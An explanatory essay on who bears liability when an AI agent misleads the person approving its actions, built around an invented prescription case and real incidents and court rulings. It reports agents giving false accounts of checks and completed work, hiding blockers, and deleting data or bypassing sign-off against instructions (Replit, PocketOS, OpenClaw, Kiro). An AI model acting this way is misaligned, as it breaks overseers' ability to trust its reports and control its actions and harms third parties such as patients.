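# Who is to blame when an AI misleads the person who approves its actions: the user, the deployer or the model?

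## What happens when an AI misinforms the person who approves its actions?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. It can send an order, pay a bill or delete a file. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so companies often configure an agent to ask a person's permission before the serious ones. That person reads what the agent has written, then approves or refuses. This formally keeps a human in charge, but the person often knows little about the task beyond the agent's message, which can be wrong. When it is wrong and the approved action hurts someone, the fault could lie with the person who approved it, the organization that deployed the agent, the company that built the underlying model or, on some views, the model itself.

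These cases have four steps. The agent makes a false statement about something that bears on the decision, such as a check it has run or the state of a file. The user believes the statement and approves a specific action. The agent carries out that action as approved. Someone then suffers a loss that a true statement would probably have prevented, because the user would have refused or looked further. If the user would have approved anyway, it is hard to blame the loss on the false statement.

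### An invented example

In this invented case, a clinician at a hospital asks an ordering agent to renew a patient's prescription. The agent replies that it has checked the allergy record and found nothing, and it asks for approval to send the order. In fact it never opened the record, which lists an allergy to that drug, added since the last prescription. The clinician approves, the agent sends the order, and the patient takes the drug and has a severe reaction. Treatment and missed earnings cost the patient $200,000. Opening the record would have taken the clinician two minutes.

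The agent falsely reported that the patient had no allergy on record and that it had checked. The second falsehood probably did more harm, because it removed the clinician's reason to look. If the agent had reported that the renewal was ready but that it hadn't read the allergy record, most clinicians would have checked the record themselves.

The clinician here is the *user*, the person who receives the AI's statement and approves the action. The hospital is the *deployer*, the organization that puts the system into service and chooses which records the agent can access and when the agent must stop for approval. A model company is the *developer*. It built the *model*, the trained software that generated the false message. No current legal system treats a model as a person whom the patient could sue. Sometimes a software vendor stands between the model company and the hospital, and in a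 small practice the clinician may be both user and deployer.

### Advice, approval and action without asking

An AI that only advises leaves the action to a person. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 publicly reported incidents, including a A$440,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte produced for an Australian government department. AI tools had fabricated academic references and a quotation from a court judgment in the report, and an academic outside the firm caught the errors only after publication. Deloitte had the whole text before anyone else relied on it. People who act on advice usually handle the material themselves first, which gives them some chance of noticing an error. For instance, a clinician who enters an order by hand may have to go through the allergy screen. If an AI agent places the order instead, it takes over those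 intermediate steps, and the clinician only reads a message and presses a button.

Other agents act with no approval at all. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a set of cautionary cases from a British accountancy body, describes how the coding agent Cursor deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. It took nine seconds, and the founder was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing. In another of the cases Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had instructed an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting. It began deleting Yue's inbox regardless, and Yue had to switch off the computer to stop it. (She later put the episode down to a "rookie mistake" of her own: she had tried the agent on a small dummy inbox, and the size of the real one caused it to lose the instruction.)

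Blame for losses like these depends on earlier decisions, such as who gave the agent its access and who tested it, because no one reviewed and approved the deletion. The clinician, by contrast, approved the order moments before it went out, and so is the easiest person to blame. But the clinician approved it believing that it had passed an allergy check, which it had not.

Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents by how far the agent worked on its own. In 453 of them autonomy was low, meaning that the user took part in each contribution the system made. In the other 242 the agent took the lead, and the user only delegated the task, approved what the agent proposed or observed what it had done. Approval therefore falls in the high-autonomy group, as does the PocketOS deletion, while the Deloitte report falls in the low-autonomy group. That grouping seems right given how much the approving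 person gets to see, although a signed approval looks to a court much more like the user's own decision. The two totals reflect which incidents became public, so they don't measure how often each kind occurs.

The same work lists several ways an approval step can fail. The agent can skip it, it can be missing for the one operation that matters, or it can become a formality. An agent can also inherit the authority of the person whose approval was supposed to restrain it. Wang and colleagues give the example of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which took over an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and caused an outage of about 13 hours in a cloud service in mainland China. Amazon disputes the emphasis on Kiro. According to ICAEW, the company attributed the outage to a misconfigured role, which could have caused the same problem with any tool or a manual change.

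None of these failures describes the clinician's case. The approval step was there, the agent stopped at it, and the clinician read the message before approving. The step failed because of what the message contained, and adding a second approval step with the same message in it would not have helped. (Whether a user can judge such a request at all is a separate matter.)

### Fault, cause and the person harmed

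Lawsuits over such a loss draw on a few basic ideas, including negligence and strict liability. *Negligence* means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. The patient could bring a negligence claim against the clinician for not opening the record, or against the hospital for deploying an agent that could report a check it hadn't run. Under *strict liability*, a party can be liable even if it was careful. In its best-known form, a company that sells a defective product owes compensation for the harm the defect causes.

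*Causation* is the link between someone's conduct and the loss. Courts generally ask first whether the loss would have happened without that conduct, and then whether the connection is close enough to justify holding that party responsible. The first test does little to distinguish between the parties in the prescription case, because the patient would have been unharmed if the agent had opened the record, if the clinician had opened it, or if the hospital's ordering software had rejected every order that lacked a logged check. All three failures count as causes, so the parties must then dispute how serious each failure was and how close it was to the harm.

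*Comparative fault* lets a court divide responsibility among parties by percentage. A party assigned 30 percent of the fault for the patient's $200,000 loss would owe $60,000, though the rules for setting and collecting these shares vary by jurisdiction.

The legal effect of the approval also depends on who suffers the loss. Suppose the agent had misinformed a shop owner, who then approved the deletion of the shop's own sales records. The owner would be the claimant, and the approval would count, if at all, as a reason to award less. In the prescription case, the loss falls on the patient, who received no message and approved nothing, so there is no carelessness on the patient's part that would reduce the award. The clinician could be the defendant, with the approval now a reason to make the clinician pay, and may want to recover some of the money from the hospital or the model company.

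Incident records already include cases in which an agent harmed someone other than its user. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent exploring what a booking system would let it do removed another member from a waitlist. When the user asked it to reverse the change, it reported that it could not restore the place. The member who lost the place had no relationship with the agent or its user. Wang and colleagues note that in high-autonomy incidents, the person who delegates the task, the person harmed and the person left to repair the damage are often three different people.

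### The Replit incident

Some parts of the invented case closely resemble real events. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a company founder, was building software with an agent from Replit, a company that sells AI coding tools. Lemkin had explicitly frozen the project and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, but it ran destructive commands and deleted a production database, which holds the live data that a working product runs on.

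The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores a database to an earlier state, would not work in this situation (Fortune, 2025). A report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, quotes a July 19 post in which Lemkin wrote that Replit had called a rollback impossible because every version of the database was gone. He added that this was wrong and that the rollback did work. Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually, so the accounts differ slightly on the method, but they agree that the data was recoverable. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or had no information about the recovery options, and either would mislead someone deciding what to do next.

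The events happened in a different order from those in the clinician's case, however. The agent deleted the database against instructions and without approval, so the deletion itself belongs with the PocketOS case. The false statement came afterwards and was relevant to a later decision about whether to attempt a recovery or give up the data. If Lemkin had believed it and approved a rebuild that overwrote what remained, all four steps would have been present, and a recoverable loss might have become permanent. He tried the rollback instead. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents make the kind of false statements users act on, and make them when a lot is at stake, but it is not a case of harm through a misinformed approval.

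Replit's remedies were all changes to the product, and none of them depends on the user being more careful. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, improvements to the rollback system and a planning-only mode that cannot change live code.

### Evidence that agents misreport their work

A single incident cannot show whether the problem is common. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest collection of user reports, drawn from 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent handled a task in a way that departed from the user's expectations. They excluded plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They identified 23 categories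 of failure by reading posts, then using a language model to search larger samples for categories they had missed. A classifier built on the same model found 6,623 separate failures in 4,367 posts across the whole collection.

Of those failures, 679 (10.3 percent) were false reports of what the agent had done. In one paraphrased example, an agent reported finishing a job across 15 files, but the user later found that one had never been updated. The ordering agent's claim to have checked the allergy record belongs in this category. Another 213 reports concerned false statements about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a file existed or a service was running, 204 concerned the tools the agent had, and 52 concerned sources that did not support what the agent cited them for. These four categories make up 17.3 percent of the total. An approval can also go wrong when everything the agent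 wrote beforehand was true. Agents took consequential actions without asking in 276 reports, and in 763 they departed from the expected course of the work, for instance from a plan that the user had already approved.

These figures do not measure how often agents misreport. People post about what annoys or surprises them, the communities lean heavily towards programming, and nobody posts about a false report they didn't notice. The classifier was also designed to be cautious. When Mittal and colleagues compared it with human annotators on 95 posts, 95 percent of the failures it flagged were correct on average across categories, but it missed about a third of the failures the annotators had marked. The researchers also found practically no correlation between the ranking of failures on Reddit and what users experience.

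For that comparison they surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and rated how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants tended to expect the more serious categories to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61), and false reports of completed work were among the failures rated both serious and hard to catch. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the position of any single category is uncertain. Still, the result fits the clinician's situation, since a message about a check that never happened looks exactly like a message about one that did. One participant now reads the code changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary, much as the clinician could open the allergy record.

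Most of those posts concern models that have since been replaced, and the evidence from the latest ones is mixed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the company's two new models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The safety documentation for the release, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on this behavior titled "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical commentary on the system card, takes even similar results as a sign of lost ground, arguing that the tests become more misleading, and the challenge harder, as models improve.

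Failing to report an obstacle can leave the user as badly informed as a false statement would. Suppose the ordering agent had tried to open the allergy record, met an access error, and then reported only that the renewal was ready to send. Every word of that message might be defensible, but the clinician would still approve an order that nobody had checked against the allergy record. OpenAI reports that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce such omissions. Whoever builds or configures an agent can add such instructions, but a clinician looking at an approval request can't tell whether anyone has.

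## Can the model be blamed, or does someone answer for it?

The model produced the false message in the prescription case, but a court dividing up the patient's $200,000 loss would assign none of it to the model. In negligence law, only those who owe a duty of care can be at fault, and only a *legal person* can owe one. A legal person is a human being or an organization, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a proposal for tracing fault through AI systems, describes AI as property under current US law. Like a dog, it can't be a defendant, and the victim of a dog bite sues the owner. Idaho and Utah have ruled out personhood for AI by statute, and a court in Hangzhou, China, has held that an AI is not a legal person.

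A model also has no money. If a court found the ordering agent 40 percent at fault in a jurisdiction where each party pays only its own share, the patient would end up $80,000 short. The clinician, the hospital and the developer would each have a reason to argue for increasing the model's share, since none of them would have to pay it.

### The responsibility gap

This legal answer doesn't settle whether anyone deserves the blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". Makers and operators are usually held responsible for a machine because they can control it, or at least predict what it will do. With a learning machine, Matthias wrote in a passage quoted by Mukherjee and Chang, the manufacturer or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour". It then seems unfair to blame them and pointless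 to blame the machine. The ordering agent raises much the same worry, because presumably no one at the model company wrote a rule telling it to say it had done checks that it had skipped.

Mukherjee and Chang think it becomes even harder to hold anyone responsible when agents direct other agents. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several subordinate agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was innocent, the agents cannot be sued, and the developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

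One way to close the gap would be to accept that an AI can do wrong. An agent pursues goals and adjusts its behavior to instructions, and the message about the allergy record looks like a lie. The law already holds corporations liable, even for crimes, although a corporation has no mind apart from the people in it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib as arguing that artificial general intelligence will arrive soon and that the law should then treat it as it treats humans.

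The comparison with corporations is weaker than it looks, because a corporation has assets to pay with and managers who can change its conduct after a costly judgment, whereas a judgment against a model would not make anyone pay or change their conduct. Giving a model legal status could also protect the people who profited from developing it. The legal scholar Michael Duffy, in an article quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), warns against ideas that would let those people avoid liability for AI's consequences. These objections to legal status don't prove that a model is incapable of wrongdoing, and someone could believe that the ordering agent lied and still want the hospital to pay.

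Matthias's argument also requires more foresight than negligence law does. A developer can know that its model will sometimes report work it hasn't done without knowing which reports will be false. Negligence generally depends on whether a reasonable party would have foreseen that general kind of harm, and users had been complaining about false reports of completed work for some time. The responsibility gap is therefore fairly narrow for compensation. It is harder to dismiss for moral blame, because a harmful message could still get through after everyone had taken sensible precautions. Strict liability could make a company pay even then, but it wouldn't show that anyone had behaved badly.

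### The Hamm chatbot case

A German court has directly addressed the argument that a company is not responsible for what its AI produces. Aesthetify, which offers minimally invasive beauty treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and offered appointments. In April 2025 a visitor asked it whether the two managing directors, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot said they were. Both are doctors, but neither had completed specialist training. The chatbot also gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist.

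Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify under Germany's unfair competition law, and the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in the association's favor on May 12, 2026. Aesthetify had argued that the chatbot generated its answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided on them. It also said an outside contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's website texts and FAQs, which contained no false claims about the directors' qualifications.

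The court accepted that nobody could trace an individual answer to a human decision, but didn't think this mattered, because Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could influence what it told customers. After the association complained, the company had the chatbot switched off, then brought it back with an instruction to respond neutrally to questions about specialists and a filter that blocked the word. The court took this as proof of the company's influence. The judges compared the chatbot to a contract generator in an earlier case, where Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated automatically produced documents as the provider's own acts.

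Aesthetify had also argued that it owed only the more limited duty of businesses such as online marketplaces, which have to take only possible and reasonable precautions when third parties use their services to break the law. The court held that the chatbot was not a third party, so the false answers were Aesthetify's own violation. It added that Aesthetify would have lost under the limited duty as well, because patients considering cosmetic treatment have an obvious interest in a doctor's qualifications, a careful operator would have expected the question and the risk of an invented answer, and Aesthetify had later fixed the problem easily. The judgment doesn't mention Matthias, but this is a fairly direct reply to him, because the company did not have to predict the exact answer to be responsible for preventing it.

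The company's last argument was that people know chatbots make mistakes and check what they are told. The judges found no basis for assuming this. They thought that many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. They did not decide whether the result would differ if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question.

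The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the association's warning letter. No patient was seeking compensation, so the court did not need to consider how much of a loss someone who relied on the chatbot should bear. It decided whose statement the false answer was, which is only the first step in a case like the clinician's.

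The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the issue was new, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). In June, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a law firm's case summary, listed the judgment as not final, and DLA Piper described the case as still on appeal. DLA Piper groups it with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision that rejected a similar argument from an airline, and suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. Two decisions, neither from a high-level court, are weak evidence of a trend, as the firm largely acknowledges. Operators still face a real risk. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, another law firm's commentary, points out that a company can't foresee every response and may learn of a violation only from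 the faulty answer itself.

### California's AB 316

California has barred the same defense by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026 according to the law firm Baker Botts, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* shows that such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, had much worse cases in mind than a wrong answer about a doctor's title. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she refers to cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

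The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defense, so the law was a precaution. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version, fearing it would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Amendments on September 2 clarified the bill's effect on other defenses and evidence (California Legislature, 2025). The final text lets a defendant present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The person suing still has to prove every part of the claim.

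In the prescription case, then, the hospital couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent had invented the allergy check on its own. AB 316 plainly allows it to argue that the clinician could have opened the record in two minutes. The hospital could also argue that it had no way of foreseeing such a message, but this comes close to the forbidden defense, and courts will have to decide where an argument about foreseeability becomes one about autonomy. The hospital can therefore still blame the clinician, but not the model. A clinician who is sued can't blame the model either, because the clinician also "used" the AI.

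### Judging conduct without a mind

Many legal rules depend on what a wrongdoer knew or intended, which makes them awkward to apply to software. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin worry that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by acting through programs that have none. They propose judging AI by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and requiring the people and organizations behind the AI to meet them. A court could then ask whether a reasonable hospital would have used an ordering agent that could report an allergy check without any record of one, and would not have to decide whether the agent meant to deceive the clinician.

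Mukherjee and Chang suggest what evidence a court might look at. They treat an AI's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight and its safety features for care. They also map how the choices of developers, deployers and users contributed to the harm. For example, if training had rewarded the ordering agent for completed orders and never penalized unsupported claims, that would be evidence against the developer. But a model's behavior is only indirect evidence about the people who built it, because a model can misreport its work despite careful development, or behave well by luck despite careless development. A patient would probably also need records of training and testing, which the company holds.

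Another possibility is *agency law*, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. In the standard legal definition, a *principal* agrees that an agent will act for them and under their control, and the agent's acts can then change the principal's legal position. Under a related rule, an employer is liable for harm that an employee causes within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful. This seems to suit AI agents well, since someone would always be responsible for what the software does.

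Desai and Riedl doubt that courts should apply agency law to AI directly, because software doesn't respond to incentives and penalties as a human agent does. They would instead use it to identify problems for engineers to solve, partly through the interfaces that control what one program can ask another to do. In the hospital, such an interface could reject any order without a logged allergy check, whatever the agent had told the clinician. They also find that current methods of training AI to behave well neglect the duty of loyalty, which requires an agent to put the principal's interests first.

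Assigning responsibility is harder still when the agent misleads the person giving it instructions. A hospital could dismiss a human assistant who lied to a clinician, and might be able to sue them, but neither remedy works against software. If a court treated the clinician as the agent's principal, the clinician would have to answer to the patient for a deception that had fooled them too. Treating the hospital as the principal seems fairer, because the hospital chose the agent and decided which records it could open.

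### Dividing the model's share between developer and deployer

If the model can't carry a share of the fault, it makes most sense to divide that share between the developer and the deployer according to what each controls. The developer decides how to train and test the model and what to tell customers about its known weaknesses. The deployer controls the agent's instructions, its access to records and when it must ask for approval. If agents at many hospitals reported checks they had never made, that would point towards the developer. If one hospital had blocked access to the allergy record and never instructed the agent to report a failed lookup, more of the fault would lie with that hospital.

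In the Hamm case, the deployer, Aesthetify, said that its contractor had developed, configured and trained the chatbot, but German unfair competition law made Aesthetify responsible for the contractor. No one sued the maker of the underlying language model. The ruling spares consumers from having to work out which company caused the error, but it doesn't settle whether a deployer can recover its costs from a vendor or developer. The court also used the later fix as proof of control. That reasoning would need care in the United States, where federal courts do not admit later repairs to prove negligence but may admit them to prove control if the defendant disputes it.

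Sometimes one company is both developer and deployer. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held on May 28 that Google was directly liable for false and damaging statements about businesses in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the protections EU law gives hosts and search engines. Google has said it will appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

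### Developers' own rules as evidence

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and a court could use these to help decide how much care a developer owed. Under Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, Claude should be honest about what it has and hasn't done. The ordering agent's message would break that rule. If the hospital's agent ran on Claude, the patient could cite the rule to argue that the developer had foreseen false reports and considered them unacceptable. US courts often admit a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care, although breaking one does not usually prove negligence by itself.

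There are good reasons not to give such rules more weight than that. They describe what a developer aims for, and a model may fall short even after careful training. If every departure from a published rule made the developer liable, companies would have a reason to publish vague rules or none. A stronger claim against the developer would be that it knew how often its model broke the rule and sold the model for hospital use without a warning.

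Under the same constitution, a user who gives Claude false context to get its help takes on part of the responsibility for any resulting harm. By the same reasoning in reverse, a clinician who approves an order because of a false allergy report should be able to shift part of the responsibility to the developer or the hospital, whichever answers for the report. But the constitution guides a model's behavior and does not bind a court. The cases also differ because the user lies, while the clinician had a professional duty to the patient and could have opened the record.

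## Is a person excused for acting on a false statement?

In law, a *misrepresentation* is a false statement of fact on which someone relies, to their own or another person's harm. The agent's message seems to fit this definition well, since it was false and the clinician acted on it. But courts are most willing to excuse someone for not checking a statement if the speaker was dishonest, and it is hard to say what dishonesty would mean for a model.

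### Fraudulent, negligent and innocent statements

The law classifies misrepresentations mainly by the speaker's state of mind. LibreTexts' *Misrepresentation*, an open textbook chapter, explains that an intentional misrepresentation is fraudulent and an unintentional one is either negligent or innocent.

In *Nielsen v. Adams* (1986), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation*, Nebraska's Supreme Court quoted a standard treatise that lists five elements of a claim for fraud, also called deceit. The claim requires that the defendant made a false representation, normally of fact, and knew or believed it was false or knew they lacked a sufficient basis for it. The defendant must also have intended the claimant to act on it. Finally, the claimant must have justifiably acted on it, and a loss must have followed. *Justifiable reliance* means the claimant was entitled, in the circumstances,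 to act on what they were told.

The second element is the most difficult. In *Derry v. Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company had wrongly told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no fraud because the directors had honestly believed what they wrote, however poor their reasons. A speaker can still commit fraud by making a statement without caring whether it is true, or by claiming to know something they are aware they don't know. A human assistant who told the clinician that the allergy record was clear without having opened it would almost certainly be doing the latter, even if the assistant sincerely expected to be right.

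A misrepresentation is negligent if the speaker believed it but was careless in making it. The claimant normally has to show that the speaker owed them a duty of care, that the statement was false or misleading, that the speaker was careless, that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. If the speaker was neither dishonest nor careless, the misrepresentation is innocent. The usual remedy is then *rescission*, which cancels a contract and puts both sides back where they started, but doesn't help a patient who has already taken the drug.

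### The duty to check under US law

American courts take many of their rules in this area from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and academics. Its rules become binding only when a court adopts them.

Under section 540, the recipient of a fraudulent statement may rely on it even if an investigation would have exposed it. The official comment says this holds even when the investigation would have required little effort or money. Section 541 makes an exception if the recipient knows the statement is false or its falsity is obvious to them. The comment gives the example of someone who buys a horse described as sound when one look would have shown it had only one eye.

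Florida's Supreme Court adopted both sections in *Besett v. Basnett* (1980). The buyers of a lodge alleged that the sellers had knowingly described 1.44 acres as about 5.5, overstated the lodge's income and said a leaking roof was new. The buyers had visited several times but did not claim to have checked any of these statements. The court let the case proceed, reasoning that negligence was "less objectionable" than fraud.

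Under this rule, a dishonest speaker could not defend itself by saying that the clinician could have opened the allergy record in two minutes. The agent's message was not obviously false. The answer might be different if the ordering screen had displayed the allergy next to the approval button.

The rule protects experienced people less once they become suspicious. In *Maya Walnut LLC v. Ly*, decided in June 2026, a grocery store in Texas was negotiating to renew its lease, but the landlord had already promised the premises to a competitor. One of the store's owners heard that the competitor was planning a "big surprise" and suspected it concerned the site, but did not ask the landlord about other tenants until months later. A jury found fraud, and the trial court awarded the store about $20.9 million. The Supreme Court of Texas upheld a later decision to award nothing, holding that a sophisticated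 party negotiating at arm's length must investigate once it doubts a statement.

A clinician who had already caught the agent inventing checks might face a similar argument, although someone using hospital software isn't negotiating with anyone. Asking the agent whether it was sure would probably not be enough. The Texas court approved of earlier cases in which asking the other side directly had been enough, but in its main example the claimant had no other way to learn the truth.

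Under section 545A, a recipient of a fraudulent statement who was careless but justified in relying on it can still recover in full. Section 552 covers negligence. It makes a business or professional liable for financial loss if it carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions and they justifiably rely on it. But unlike in fraud, section 552A denies recovery to anyone who was negligent in relying on the information.

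Some states have softened that bar. In *Kramer v. Petisi* (2008), a Connecticut homebuyer asked where the property ended, and the sellers' real estate agent wrongly identified a fence on the neighbors' land as the boundary. The buyer closed the $1.4 million purchase without a new survey. Connecticut uses comparative fault for such claims, but a claimant who bears more than half the fault gets nothing. The jury put the buyer's share at 60 percent. The buyer cited older cases that had excused purchasers for not getting a survey, but those cases involved fraud, and the Connecticut Supreme Court refused to extend them.

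Suppose the shop owner who approved deleting the shop's own sales records after an agent's false report must spend $50,000 to replace them. Assuming the owner's reliance on the report was justifiable apart from any carelessness, the award would vary as follows.

| Basis of the claim | Owner 40 percent at fault | Owner 60 percent at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud (section 545A) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
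| Negligence (section 552A as written) | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence (Connecticut's rule) | $30,000 | $0 |

Jurors may also assign more blame to the owner because they can't assign any to the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 people in the United States act as mock jurors in short written cases, including one about lost data. At first the participants could assign fault to the AI system, and 36 percent of them did. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Participants moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the AI's user in 27 to 73 percent of the relevant responses, depending on how the researchers counted. That range is wide, and the participants didn't deliberate as a real jury would. But the shop owner is both victim and user, so either shift could push the owner's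 share past 50 percent.

### Physical injury and harm to third persons

Sections 310 and 311 apply when a false statement leads to physical harm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania said in *King v. Auto Max* (2024) that section 552 governs financial injury and section 311 governs physical injury. The patient's loss comes from a physical reaction, so section 311 is the natural place to start.

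Section 310 covers a speaker who knows that a statement is false, or who knows "that he has not the knowledge which he professes". It applies only if the speaker also intends the statement to prompt an action that carries an unreasonable risk of physical harm, or should realize that it is likely to. Section 311 covers a speaker who is careless in finding out whether information is accurate or in communicating it. It protects the person who receives the information and third persons whom the speaker should expect the resulting action to endanger.

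California's Supreme Court relied on both sections in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). According to the complaint, four school districts had written glowing references for a former employee, Robert Gadams, despite knowing of complaints about sexual misconduct. Another district hired Gadams, who then assaulted a 13-year-old student. The student had never seen the letters, just as the patient never saw the agent's message. The court held that people who write references owe third persons a duty not to misrepresent a former employee if doing so creates a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury.

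The districts argued that they had merely left things out. The court called the letters misleading half-truths, because anyone who volunteers some facts must also disclose any others that materially qualify them. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that fails to open the allergy record and reports only that the renewal is ready to send. A court might reasonably read "ready" as implying that the usual checks were complete.

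An earlier Californian case, *Garcia v. Superior Court* (1990), shows the limits of section 311. A parole officer told a woman that a parolee who had threatened to kill her was "not going to come looking" for her, and the man later kidnapped and killed her. The court held that the officer, having chosen to speak about her safety, had to take reasonable care, even though the information was free. But her children, who were suing, also had to allege that she had actually and reasonably relied on the reassurance. They had described her fear in their complaint but had not alleged that she believed the officer, so the court let them amend it.

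A person may approve an action without relying on the agent's false statement about it. For example, a clinician who clicks through every request without reading it has not relied on anything the agent wrote, even if the message was false and the patient was hurt.

### The English cases

English law has excused people from checking what they are told since at least *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881). Redgrave, an elderly solicitor, was looking for a partner who would also buy the house that went with the practice. He told Hurd that the practice brought in £300 a year, produced summaries showing about £200, and said that other papers in the office accounted for the rest. Hurd agreed to buy without reading those papers, which showed almost no other business, and later refused to complete the purchase. The Court of Appeal let Hurd cancel the contract, holding that he could do so even though he had had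 the chance to discover the truth. But his claim for damages for fraud failed because he had not alleged that Redgrave knew the figure was false.

The rule in *Redgrave* is attractive for cases involving AI because it doesn't require dishonesty. But its remedy is to cancel the contract, and an approved action often can't be reversed.

Damages for careless statements outside a contract came much later, with *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency had asked, through its own bank, whether a client was creditworthy. The client's bank gave a favorable answer, the client failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who takes on responsibility for giving information can owe a duty of care to a person who reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost, because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility". (A general notice that AI can make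 mistakes is vaguer than that.)

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group supported by the Ministry of Justice, applied these principles to AI in a legal statement of July 7, 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce legal statement on AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind courts. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that it suggests a business is probably responsible for a chatbot it presents as speaking on its behalf, but someone who merely passes on text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes that no English authority decides whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person. It also reports that a court may reduce a careless user's damages, but is less likely to do so for a consumer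 than for a business.

### A speaker without a state of mind

Under the US rules, whether a careless user can recover damages depends largely on the speaker's state of mind. Courts don't recognize a model as having one, so its false statements are negligent at most, unless a court finds that a person or company behind it was dishonest. A negligent speaker can use the user's carelessness as a defense.

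This gives an odd result, because the clinician has the same information and the same reason to approve whether the false report of the allergy check comes from a human assistant or an agent. The clinician could rely on the assistant's report without spending two minutes to confirm it, but if the agent made the same report, whoever answers for the agent might be able to argue in defense that the clinician should have checked.

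In *Kramer*, the Connecticut court explained the distinction by quoting a Minnesota decision that treats intentional wrongdoing as different in kind from carelessness, so that a jury can't sensibly weigh one against the other. If nobody lied, the jury can compare the hospital's care with the clinician's. This is a good reason not to punish the hospital as a fraudster, but a less convincing reason to expect more checking from the clinician, who couldn't tell from the message whether anyone had lied.

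One way to restore the stronger protection would be to look for knowledge in the developer or deployer. A developer that tests its model may know that the model sometimes reports checks it never made. The patient could argue that a company meets section 310's requirement of professing knowledge it doesn't have if it lets an agent report completed checks while knowing that some never happened.

Whether a hospital is liable for fraud when its AI agent makes a false report depends on what the hospital knows. If the agent misreports one check in 5,000, the hospital can honestly believe any particular report, even while knowing that some are wrong. Under *Derry v. Peek*, that belief would defeat a claim of fraud. But if the hospital knew that the agent had no access to allergy records and still let it report that it had checked them, a court could well find this reckless, much like printing "allergies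 checked" on every order form in advance.

Under the UK statement, a chatbot's false statement could similarly give rise to deceit, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), but only if the developer or user either intended the false output or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. Few cases are likely to meet this test, because most hospitals and developers want their agents to be accurate.

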